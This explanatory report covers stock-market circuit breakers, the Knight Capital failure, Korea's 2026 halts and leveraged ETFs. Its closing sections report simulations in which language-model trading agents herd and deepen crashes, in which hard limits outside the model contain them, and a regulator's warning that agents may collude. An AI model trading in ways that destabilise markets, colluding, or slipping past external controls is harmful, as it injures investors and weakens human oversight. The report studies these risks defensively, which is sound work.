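Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) is the most complex of these rules. The LULD Plan sets a reference price for each stock, normally the average price of its trades over the past five minutes, and a price band around it. The band extends 5% either side for shares in the S&P 500 and other large companies, and 10% for most other shares above $3.

Suppose a large company's shares have been trading at $100, so the band runs from $95 to $105. Then a fund starts to sell heavily.

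1. Buyers at $99, $98 and so on run out, until the lowest price anyone is asking is $95. The stock enters a limit state. Shares can still trade at $95, but a buyer offering $94 can't get any.
2. If buyers take all the shares on sale at $95 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading continues.
3. If some are still on sale after 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading everywhere for five minutes, and it may extend the pause by another five.
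4. The stock reopens with an auction. If the orders balance at $92, it reopens at $92.

The rule therefore only delays a fall below $95, whereas a fixed cap would prevent it. The band also moves with the price, but the reference price stays in place for at least 30 seconds and changes only if the new average differs from it by 1% or more. If the average drops to $99.20, the band stays where it was, but if it drops to $98, the band becomes $93.10 to $102.90. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the band for large companies doubles.

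Most limit states end quickly. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 97,195 of them in 2025, of which 10,763 (about 11%) led to a pause, or 43 pauses on an average trading day. The committee saw no need to adjust the bands, although these counts don't show how many pauses were false trips.

There were also more than a million straddle states, in which the best price on one side of the market is outside the band and the best price on the other side is inside it. For example, the highest buying price might be $94 and the lowest selling price $97. Nothing can trade at $94, but no pause starts automatically. The main exchange may declare one if trading looks abnormal.

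### What the rules miss

A stock can slide slowly without tripping Limit Up-Limit Down, because the band follows the price. Suppose a stock falls by 1% a minute, with trades spread evenly over time. The five-minute average is then about 2.5% above the latest price, and the reference price can be another 1% above that average. The stock stays within about 3.5% of its reference price and never reaches the 5% limit, even as it falls from $100 to less than $55 in an hour. To trip the rule, it would have to fall by about 1.6% a minute.

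The market-wide halt measures falls from the previous day's close, so it catches a slow slide within one day. But that starting point resets each morning, so five daily falls of 6.9% would take 30% off the index without triggering a halt. In March 2020 the 7% level triggered four halts, but Kodres points out that the 13% level never triggered one, even though the market fell by about a third from its peak.

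A different problem is that a halt can start late when prices move outside trading hours. On 9 March 2020, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down 7% at about 9:10 am, before the market opened. The official index opened only 3.6% down, because it uses the previous day's price for any stock that has not yet traded. Many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange open late because its opening auction is partly manual. Connault calculates that up-to-date prices would have triggered the halt one second after the market opened at 9:30, but the halt began more than four minutes later.

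James Angel, a finance professor quoted in IFLR's *PRIMER*, argued that halting so soon after the opening made no sense, since the market had been closed all night and had just reopened with an auction. Measuring falls from the opening auction would avoid these early halts. But it would also ignore overnight moves, so a 6% fall before the opening and another 6% during the day would not trigger a halt.

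The number of hours without protection is about to fall. Five US exchanges plan to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026, which will keep shares trading 23 hours a day on weekdays (Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*). Overnight trading on other platforms makes up about 0.9% of share volume, but it grew by 359% in a year (Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges*, 2026).

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) creates temporary price bands for overnight trading, from 9 pm to 4 am. The exchanges start from two prices, the official close and a sale from the early evening. They generally set the lower limit 20% below the lower price and the upper limit 20% above the higher one. If a stock closes at $100 and the early-evening sale is at $90, it can trade between $72 and $120 that night.

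These limits stay fixed overnight, so a gradual price decline doesn't shift them. Reaching a limit doesn't trigger a pause, but the stock's main exchange can order a halt if, for instance, orders keep arriving outside the band. The halt lasts until the session ends, when more buyers and sellers are likely to be present. The bands lapse at 4 am so that prices can react freely to company news, which often comes out before the market opens. No bands then apply for five and a half hours, until the daytime bands begin.

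The rules also respond late to a shock in another market, because each is triggered only by its own input. Korea's halt can't trip until Korean shares have fallen, even if the cause is in the US. The Korea Times, for example, attributed the ninth halt partly to US inflation figures. Limit Up-Limit Down does not cover options, so a stock's price band does not limit the price of options on that stock.

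### Checks inside the firm

Halts respond to prices, so they can miss a firm that is rapidly buying shares by mistake while their prices barely move. The firm's own systems can detect this much sooner. SEC Rule 15c3-5, which the regulator adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the checks must be reasonably designed to stop two kinds of order:

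- orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a credit or capital limit set beforehand;
- orders that appear to be errors, because their price or size is out of range, too many arrive in a short period, or they duplicate earlier ones.

The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. In the European Union, the RTS 6 rules also require algorithmic trading firms to have a kill function, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. It can't undo completed trades, so its value depends on how soon somebody uses it.

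### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. One of its systems, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders for various exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new SMARS code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

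That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was complete. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

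When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth began sending child orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million. The error repeated at a steady rate instead of growing on each pass, like the accounting agent that made 15,000 paid calls in an hour.

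Knight had several limits, but none of them stopped the orders. One restricted how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it did not limit the number of orders or apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, which its holdings would have passed in about a second at that morning's average rate. No software connected this limit to the flow of orders. Managers watched the holdings on a screen that did not display the limit, so staff had to remember it. The screen also sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

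The SEC found that Knight had neither an automatic firm-wide capital limit nor a check at the last point before orders went to the market. Comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it could have exposed the fault, whatever its cause. When Knight reviewed its controls the year before, it listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

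From about 8:01 am, an internal system also sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, the technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg there too. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

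In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). In an earlier accident, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data to quote live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a checklist item, but did not check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

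## What happens to markets around trading halts

A trading halt can move prices before it takes effect, because traders know where the threshold is. Some will hurry to sell while they still can, which pushes prices closer to the threshold. Traders call this the magnet effect. A halt could therefore cause some of the panic it is meant to stop, though the evidence conflicts on how often this happens.

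### Why prices fall faster near the threshold

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect from a model of trading around a market-wide halt. A 2017 draft with the same title, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, sets out the basic version. Two investors trade a share and a riskless bond during one day, and the share pays a single dividend at the end of the day. Both investors have the same information, but one expects the dividend to grow faster. Without the halt, the market works perfectly.

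In that case the price is an average of the two investors' valuations, weighted by their wealth. The optimist borrows to hold extra shares, which is safe as long as the optimist can sell some whenever the price falls.

Now suppose the market closes for the rest of the day once the price reaches a threshold. An optimist still in debt at that point would be unable to sell, and would default if the dividend were bad enough. So the optimist clears the debt before the closure by selling shares to the pessimist, who buys them only at the pessimist's own valuation. The price at the threshold therefore equals that valuation, even if the pessimist owns very little of the market's wealth.

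For example, suppose the optimist values the share at $101, the pessimist values it at $97, and the optimist has three quarters of the wealth. The price is then $100. If bad news lowers both valuations equally, each must fall by $7 for the price to reach $93 without a halt. With a halt at $93, a fall of $4 is enough, because the pessimist's valuation is then $93.

So $4 of bad news lowers the price by almost $7. The price starts slightly below $100 because the investors allow for a possible closure in advance. Most of the extra fall comes near the threshold, where the optimist is closest to having to sell. Prices become more volatile there, and the chance of a halt rises faster than the news alone would justify. The effect is stronger early in the day, when a closure would last longer. It is also stronger when pessimists are few, because the price then has a larger gap to cross. The gap is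 $3 in the example, but would be $2 if the two investors were equally wealthy.

A designer who sets a threshold from past data will therefore underestimate how often the rule trips, because an index that fell by 7% once in ten years without a halt will do so more often once there is a halt at 7%. In the model, a tight threshold makes very large price ranges within a day rarer but moderately large ones more common.

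In the 2017 draft, the halt reduces welfare because it stops investors from trading to share risk. In the 2024 paper, it can raise or lower welfare, because some investors trade on mistaken beliefs about the share's prospects. They lose money on these trades on average, so closing the market may leave them better off. The result depends on how much of the trading is useful risk-sharing and how much is irrational speculation, which a regulator can't easily measure.

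### Evidence from futures prices

Market-wide halts are too rare to study on their own, as the US rule tripped only once between 1988 and the start of 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how Chen's team instead studied the approach to a halt, which happens to some extent on every day of falling prices. Using transactions in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, they measured how far the market was from the nearest halt threshold. As the market got closer to it, trading volume rose, large falls became more likely, and volatility rose at an accelerating rate.

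All of this fits the model, but a market that has fallen 5% in a day is usually in the middle of bad news, and prices would be volatile with or without a halt. The acceleration is better evidence, although volatility could also accelerate with the size of a fall for reasons unrelated to thresholds.

### The 1997 halt and China's four-day rule

On 27 October 1997 a circuit breaker halted US stock trading at 2:36 pm, when the Dow Jones index was down 350 points, or 4.54%. Trading resumed half an hour later. Prices fell rapidly, and within 24 minutes the index was down 550 points, the next threshold, which closed the market early. The market stabilised the next day.

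China's experience in January 2016 was more extreme. After a turbulent year, its regulator introduced a 15-minute halt if an index of 300 major shares fell by 5% from the previous close, and a closure for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. The index triggered both on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. Chen and colleagues report that the fall reached 7% seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index triggered both again, the whole session lasted 30 minutes, and the regulator suspended the rule that day.

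Chen argues that a 5% threshold was too tight for a market as volatile as China's, so fairly modest news could trip it. The small gap between the two levels probably made things worse. When trading resumed, investors were two percentage points from being locked in for the day, so they had a strong reason to sell at once. This is close to the situation in the model.

The 1997 halt had a similar flaw, because its two thresholds were only about 2.6% of the index apart. Today's US thresholds of 7% and 13% are much further apart, and none of the four halts in March 2020 led to another on the same day. These are too few cases to prove the gap matters, since the news may have been worse on the days when a second halt followed. Still, a designer could widen the gap with little downside.

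### March 2020

The four US halts of March 2020 occurred within a ten-day period, as COVID-19 reached the country. Chen told Vereckey that the data contained "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

High-frequency trading data from around the four halts support a more favourable view. On average, after trading resumed, share returns became steadier, trading costs fell, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Traders also tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, rather than rushing to trade as the magnet effect would predict.

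The calmer trading afterwards contradicts the model less than it seems to. In the model, the harm comes from the threat of a halt. Once the 7% halt is over, it can't happen again that day, and the next threshold is a long way off. Trading could have become calmer because investors had time to think, or because they no longer feared being locked in.

The evidence about the minutes before a halt conflicts, and the methods may explain why. The futures data cover about eight years, and almost all of those days had no halt, while the favourable evidence comes from four halts. On 9 March, most of the fall also came before the opening, so shareholders had only a few minutes to rush to sell before the halt.

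### Korea's eleven halts

Korea provided far more cases in 2026. The KOSPI's 8% halt, introduced in 2000, had been triggered six times by the end of 2025. The halt of 15 October was the tenth of 2026, according to 이 (2026), in *코스피·코스닥 동반 ‘서킷’… 하이닉스 -11%·삼성전기 -16% 폭락*, and the one of 6 November was the eleventh, according to 세계일보's *코스피, 8%대 급락에 서킷브레이커…20분간 매매중단후 재개*. The Korea Times called the October halt the ninth, but it had miscounted in July. It called the 13 July halt the seventh in *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), then gave the 28 July halt the same number.

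The sidecar, Korea's pause for program trading, tripped much more often. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that it had tripped 43 times on the KOSPI by 30 July, compared with 26 times in the 2008 financial crisis. On 28 and 29 July it tripped early in the day, prices kept falling, and the full halt followed.

Critics told Lee that orders pile up during the five-minute pause and then flood in, and that investors may rush to trade as prices near the trigger. Others replied that share prices had risen too far and were bound to fall. Prices alone can't show which explanation is right, because they would look much the same whether the pause had no effect or made the fall worse. The sidecar also doesn't apply to individual investors' ordinary orders or to any futures trading, so it is a weak test of what a full halt does. The US abandoned its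 version in 1999, after the SEC found that trading halts could interfere with how markets find the right price.

After the full halts, the KOSPI sometimes recovered within hours:

- On 9 March it was 6.49% down by 2:30 pm, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Falls 6% but Trims Losses After Circuit Breaker... KOSDAQ Down 5%* (2026).
- On 8 June it had fallen by more than 8% soon after the opening, but Edaily had it only 4.99% down at 9:37 am.
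- On 26 June it closed 5.81% down, as a caption in Financial News' *Even the Enforcement Decree Was Amended to Open Up ETFs* (2026) records.

On other days the index kept falling after the halt. It closed down 12.06% on 4 March, according to Bloomingbit's *A ‘promised rebound’ within 30 days*, and about 10% on 23 June, according to 김's (2026) *하루 만에 상승폭 다시 반납한 코스피… 올해만 5번째 서킷브레이커*.

Korean investors had come to expect a rebound the day after a halt. Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026) found one after nine of the first 12 halts, including a rise of 9.6% on 5 March. The pattern was suggestive at best, since 12 fair coin tosses would produce nine or more heads about 7% of the time. It then weakened, as the index fell another 5.4% the day after the 7 July halt, and the 28 July halt was followed by another on 29 July. In October the index rebounded again, but by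 only 2% after a 7.6% fall, according to 김 (2026), in *코스피, 급락후 반발매수에 2.1%↑…8거래일만에 반등*.

On 4 December a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets helped send the KOSPI down about 4.5%. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) describes the five-minute suspension that followed.

### Funds that have to sell when prices fall

Many Koreans blamed the falls on 16 exchange-traded funds (ETFs, which investors buy and sell like shares) that began trading in Korea on 27 May. Each is tied to a single chipmaker's stock, either Samsung Electronics or SK hynix, and most are designed to deliver twice that stock's daily return. Korea JoongAng Daily's *A familiar Wall Street fund structure rattles Korean markets* put the two companies at 52% of the KOSPI's total value, so large moves in their shares also move the index.

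AMRO, a research body that monitors East Asian economies, explains the mechanism with a fund that has $100 of assets. To double a stock's return, the fund needs $200 of exposure, which it gets by combining shares with derivatives. If the stock rises by 1%, the exposure grows to $202 and the assets to $102. The fund now needs $204 of exposure, so it buys $2 more. If the stock falls by 1%, the fund has $198 of exposure but needs only $196, so it sells $2.

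More generally, a fund with assets A that promises L times a stock's daily return r has to buy

$$LA(1+Lr) - LA(1+r) = L(L-1)\,A\,r$$

at the end of the day, and a negative result means a sale. For L = 2 this is 2Ar, which gives AMRO's $2. For an inverse fund with L = −1, which rises when the stock falls, it is also 2Ar. Inverse funds therefore don't cancel out the others' trades, as one might expect. They add to them.

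The Investor's *16 funds launched at market's peak* reports that the Korean funds' assets peaked at 17.6 trillion won at the end of June. If we treat them all as having twofold leverage, a 10% fall in both stocks would have forced them to sell about 3.5 trillion won's worth by the close. For comparison, foreign investors sold a net 2.9 trillion won of KOSPI shares on 15 October, a day of heavy selling.

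This is a feedback loop, and its gain depends on how far such sales move the price. According to AMRO, the funds' assets stayed below 1% of the two companies' market value. At 1%, a 10% price fall would make the funds sell 0.2% of the companies' shares. If that lowers the price by another 2%, the gain is 0.2, and further rounds bring the total fall to 12.5%. The loop would run away on its own only if selling 0.2% of the shares lowered the price by at least 10%, which seems unlikely for two of the country's most heavily traded stocks.

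That estimate leaves out funds listed outside Korea. According to 聯合新聞網's *韓股今年第9度熔斷 個股槓桿型ETF如何加劇市場波動*, a 2x leveraged SK hynix fund in Hong Kong had about $4 billion in late July, after losing 83% of its assets in a month. Its peak must have been around $24 billion, roughly twice the combined peak of the Korean funds.

Investors can also offset the selling. If they put $1 of new money into AMRO's fund after a 1% fall, the fund has $99 of assets and needs exactly the $198 of exposure it already has. AMRO notes that investors in these funds often buy after falls. By the end of July, however, a strategist quoted by The Investor was seeing weaker inflows, especially into the Samsung funds, so new money was offsetting less of the selling as losses grew.

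AMRO finds mixed evidence on whether funds make markets more volatile. Funds that track a broad index spread their trades over many stocks and may have little effect. A fund tied to one stock can make that stock more volatile, and also the whole market if the stock is a large part of the index.

The timing of the halts is another reason the funds can't fully explain them. The halts on 13 July, 28 July, 15 October and 6 November all began between 9:03 am and 1:28 pm, hours before the funds rebalance, so the funds' closing trades on those days can't have caused them. The funds could still have contributed indirectly, because fast traders can predict the closing trades and sell ahead of them. The market was also volatile before the funds existed. Of the 35 sidecars that Korea JoongAng Daily counted by mid-July, 18 came before the funds launched, though the other 17 came in only about seven weeks.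 SK hynix shares had also moved almost in step with those of Micron, an American memory-chip maker, since late 2025, which points to worldwide demand for chips as the larger cause.

### What the regulator did

On 16 July Korea's Financial Services Commission suspended new listings of single-stock leveraged funds and banned advertising for the existing ones. Its *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026) also raised investors' minimum deposit from 10 million to 30 million won and required all of it in cash. Mandatory training rose from two hours to three, and from November investors were to trade at least 20 shares at a time. The commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026) added a compulsory session of mock trading.

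These rules reduce demand for the funds but don't change how they rebalance. AMRO suggests spreading the trades over a longer period instead of concentrating them at the close. Hong Kong's regulators let funds lower their leverage in turbulent markets. By the formula above, a fund that targets 1.5 times the daily return trades 0.75Ar instead of 2Ar, which is over 60% less. But to lower its leverage from 2 to 1.5, AMRO's $100 fund has to sell $50 of exposure, as much as it would sell after a 25% fall in the stock, so waiting for a crash to do this will make the crash worse.

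Nine of the year's 11 halts came before August. The new rules may not explain why there were fewer afterward, because the funds' assets had already dropped to 9.92 trillion won by the end of July, before the higher deposit took effect. That drop alone would have cut their forced trading by more than 40%.

### Thresholds tied to volatility

Chen recommends setting a threshold relative to a market's normal volatility. Korea's rule shows why. The KOSPI's volatility index, which measures the price swings traders expect over a year, stayed mostly below 30 for decades, but by late July it had been above 80 for almost six weeks. A reading of 30 corresponds to a typical daily move of 1.9%, and a reading of 80 to about 5%.

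| Volatility index | Typical daily move | An 8% fall, in typical moves | How often the index would touch −8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.9% | 4.2 | Less than once a century |
| 80 | 5.0% | 1.6 | About one trading day in nine |

The last column assumes normally distributed moves, which understates how often extreme falls happen in calm periods. It still explains much of why a rule built for emergencies tripped seven times between 8 June and 29 July, since falls large enough to trigger it had become fairly ordinary.

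Scaling the threshold to volatility would have avoided most of these halts, but a feedback loop that makes prices volatile would then also raise the threshold meant to stop it. At a volatility reading of 80, the equivalent of the 8% threshold is a fall of about 21%. Using volatility from a calmer period keeps the loop from raising the threshold, but the threshold is then out of date whenever the market has changed for good reasons.

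Chen also told Vereckey that a halt probably shouldn't depend on the price level alone, and that regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. This idea seems more promising, because the clogged order systems of 1987 were visible in the trading itself, and a steep but orderly fall would not trigger such a rule. But somebody would have to define disorder precisely enough for a computer to detect it within seconds, and Chen acknowledges that his model is still some way from an optimal design.

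### Why the effect is so hard to measure

Halts happen only on extreme days, and nobody can observe how the same day would have gone without one. If prices recover after a halt, they might have recovered anyway because temporary selling pressure had pushed them too low. If they keep falling, the news may have been bad enough to justify the fall. Comparing these days with ordinary ones doesn't help, since ordinary days have neither the halt nor the news.

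Researchers could isolate what a halt does once it triggers by comparing days when the KOSPI fell by 7.9% with days when it fell by 8%, because the news should be about equally bad. This comparison would miss the magnet effect, because traders have just as much reason to rush to trade before a possible halt on the 7.9% days as on the 8% days. Even Korea, with 17 halts in 26 years under conditions as different as those of 2001 and 2026, has too few cases for a precise answer.

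Chen's model avoids the problem by calculating prices for the same news with and without a halt, but its results depend on how well its two investors represent real ones. Researchers can make the same comparison in simulated markets with many artificial traders, and can also change how those traders behave.

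## Simulated tests of hard limits on AI trading agents

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, ran this kind of comparison with simulated traders that make decisions the way real language models do. The public already uses language-model agents to trade, and Robinhood, an American retail broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts for them by September 2026. Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model, and none of the seven designs with released code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. The released programs can't place orders, so anyone who connects one to a broker would have to add that ability as well as the limits.

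### How three models trade

The researchers first measured how gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash handle a holding of 300 shares. They gave each model 108 market snapshots, three times each. Each snapshot showed recent prices and the profit or loss on the shares. Half also included an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company's accounts. The model had to answer buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares.

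DeepSeek and Gemini always sold when they saw the headline, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares. Their responses differed more when only the price moved. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases if the price had just dropped by 6% and the shares were already 3% below their purchase price. After a fall, Gemini often bought more if the shares were newly bought, but sometimes sold if they were already losing money.

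Up to 800 agents act on these measured probabilities in a simulated market, which runs for an hour in one-second steps. Each agent holds 300 shares of a stock worth $100 and makes a decision every four minutes, with the agents' decisions staggered. Four minutes is about the minimum that TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, needs for one decision. An agent that sells does so in one order for all its shares. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

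The researchers applied three shocks: the headline, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes that imitates the Flash Crash of 2010. Without agents, these lowered the price by 0.1%, 2.6% and 9.2%. The last two figures follow almost directly from the value traders' rule. The larger sale averages 733 shares a second, and value traders buy that many when the price is $9.17 (733/80) too low.

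Together, 400 agents own 120,000 shares, the same number as in the smaller sale. After the headline, they sell these shares within about four minutes instead of ten, and the price falls by 9.6% on average. A steady flow at that rate would lower the price by only about 6%. The rest of the drop probably comes from orders that by chance arrive close together, and from a rule that makes each sale move the price more when the market is volatile.

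Agents that sell on falling prices also make a crash worse even without a news headline. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the 9.2% crash deepened to 17.3%, and with 800 it reached 23.7%. With Luna agents, it stayed at 9.2%. Faster decisions made the crash deeper because the agents sold sooner as the price fell. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute, the price fell by 35.9%.

### Why the exchange's pause did not start

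Wang and Saxena then added Limit Up-Limit Down, the US pause for single stocks. The pause did not start in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the agents' sales arrive over several minutes and the price band follows the price down. Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. The average price over the past five minutes is then $96.80, so the lower limit is $91.96, just below the current price. A burst of sales might push the price to the limit, but the pause starts only if the price stays there for 15 seconds.

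The simulated band follows the average continuously. The real reference price moves in steps of at least 1% and so lags slightly, so the real rule might pause trading during some of these falls. In the larger crash, the simulated pause did start, about twice per run, and with 400 DeepSeek agents it reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%.

### An order freeze and a loss limit

Two other controls worked much better. The first, an order freeze, stops agents from placing new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within a minute by more than three standard deviations of its one-minute moves in a calm market. Judging by the simulation's noise settings, that threshold is a fall of only about 0.2%, compared with the exchange's 5%.

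The second control caps each holding at 300 shares and stops an agent from trading once it has lost more than 3% of a full position, though the agent keeps its shares. Both controls run outside the language model and use market prices directly, so they can act without waiting for the model's answer, and nothing the model reads can stop them from acting. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

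| Controls | Headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Loss and position limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The loss limit is weaker after the headline because the agents start to sell before they have lost anything. With that limit alone, the price still fell by at least 5% in 6% of headline runs. Adding the loss limit to the freeze did not change these averages. It would probably matter more in a slow decline that never trips the freeze, but none of the three shocks was of that kind.

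The freeze's low threshold causes false trips. A single agent's order moves the price by about 12 cents, so two sales close together can trigger a freeze. In a calm hour, the freeze tripped 0.6 times on average with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents, which trade more. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini agents would be unable to trade for about 40% of a calm hour. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced the trips to 0.2 an hour with DeepSeek and 1.5 with Gemini. With this threshold and the loss limit both in place, the price fall in each shock stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

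Halting could also trap investors in a stock whose true value has fallen. To test this, the researchers lowered the stock's true value by 8%, to $92. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price to around $82 or $83 before it recovered, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With both controls, the price ended within 0.1% of $92. This result depends on the value traders, who recognise the new value at once and keep buying until the price reaches it, and investors in a real stock can't count on such buyers.

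### Stopping an agent or selling its shares

A stop-loss, a more familiar way to limit losses, is an order that sells shares automatically once the price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss at the same 3%, the price collapsed by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

In the simulation, the stock trades close to $100 before the shock, so the agents' stop-losses lie close together near $97. The first agent to reach its stop sells 300 shares, which lowers the price by 12 cents. That triggers every other stop-loss within those 12 cents, and the resulting sales trigger more. At $97 the value traders buy only 240 shares a second, fewer than a single agent sells. If all 400 agents sell within a few seconds, their 120,000 shares lower the price by about $48, and by more once volatility has raised the impact of each sale.

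Bainier, Fyon and colleagues (2026), in *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback*, derive a general condition for such cascades. Let Φ(d) be the number of shares that stop-losses sell once the price is d below its recent average, and let λ be the amount by which each share sold lowers the price. (They measure prices in logarithms, which makes little difference for small falls.) A small further fall triggers Φ′(d) times as many extra sales, and these lower the price again. The cascade can sustain itself when

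$$\lambda\,\Phi'(d) > 1$$

The left-hand side is the loop gain. If the 400 agents' stops are spread evenly over one dollar, it is 0.0004 × 120,000 = 48. The stops would have to be spread over $48 to bring it down to 1. In this model, a sudden fall can start a cascade, while an equally large but slow decline may trigger very few stops because the recent average falls too. Bainier and colleagues have not yet tested the condition on real market data.

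The order freeze didn't help, because the stop-losses bypassed it and went straight to the market. Even with the freeze on, all 150 runs of the larger crash ended in collapse.

A halt works because an agent that reaches its limit adds no more sales to the loop, but it doesn't cap the investor's loss. If the stock keeps falling, somebody still has to decide whether to sell, and the investor may lose far more than 3% in the meantime. For an investor acting alone, a stop-loss may well be the better choice, since selling 300 shares hardly moves the price. Stop-losses become dangerous when hundreds of agents have nearly the same threshold, which no single investor can see.

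### Changing the agents and the market

The crash after the headline depends heavily on how close together the agents sell. When Wang and Saxena let the time between decisions vary from one to ten minutes, 400 DeepSeek agents caused a fall of at least 5% in only 13% of runs instead of all of them. With 600 agents, this rose to 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders similarly prevented every such crash with 200 agents but none with 400.

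The researchers also gave the agents five investor personas, including a long-term saver and a day trader. With these personas, only 4% of headline runs with 200 DeepSeek agents crashed, though every run with 400 agents still did. But Luna, which had ignored price moves under the ordinary prompt, sold when prices fell if given the momentum-trader persona. A mix of 400 Luna agents with these personas deepened the larger crash from 9.2% to 12.7%.

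It takes more agents to crash a deeper market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every headline run. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but they would all have to use the same model and each hold roughly $30,000 of the same stock.

In another check, Luna made live decisions for each agent during the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that the agents' sales had already moved. The market crashed in 14 of 15 runs, as it had with the measured probabilities. Across all 15 variations of the market and the agents, the freeze and the loss limit together kept the fall within 1.1 percentage points of the fall without agents.

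The ranking of the controls is more trustworthy than the number of agents needed for a crash, because the simulation has only one stock and its value traders never panic. With half as many value traders, the larger crash reached 18.4% without agents and 31.6% with 400 agents.

### How alike AI traders are

All of this matters less if real agents disagree with each other. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainders were correlated between models, and more strongly between capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. A shared component made up about half of the remainders' variance. As with reward models that share errors, adding more agents can't average this component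 out, so even a very large number of agents would be only about as steady as two independent ones. The study tested only seven models, however.

Similar behaviour can also help a market. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with language models in a simulation, the price followed the true value more closely. This stopped when every agent read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. The pricing error with only language models trading was then five to seven times the error with only random traders. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the result may partly reflect agents following instructions.

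Other experiments give mixed evidence on how similarly AI agents trade. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models mostly traded near an asset's true value and produced weaker bubbles than people do, but their final portfolios were more alike than people's. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that behaviour varied widely between models in a small laboratory market. Wang and Saxena's three models all usually sold on the investigation headline, but when the researchers replayed a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, DeepSeek sold in 99% of decisions and Gemini in 90%, while Luna nearly always held.

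*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that agents with similar training could trigger their stop-losses at the same time. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) suggests that regulators could put "cognitive guardrails" into the agents' prompts. The persona experiment showed that prompts can change how a model trades, but a guardrail in a prompt works only if the model follows it, and it can't take effect before the model's next decision.

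### What regulators have said

Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to find out which features of agents cause herding. In the same month as the speech, according to Wang and Saxena, Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC 13 questions about correlated trading by AI agents.

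The Bank of England issued further warnings in November. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also sees a risk that agents will collude. The committee's latest assessment covers how markets could react when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

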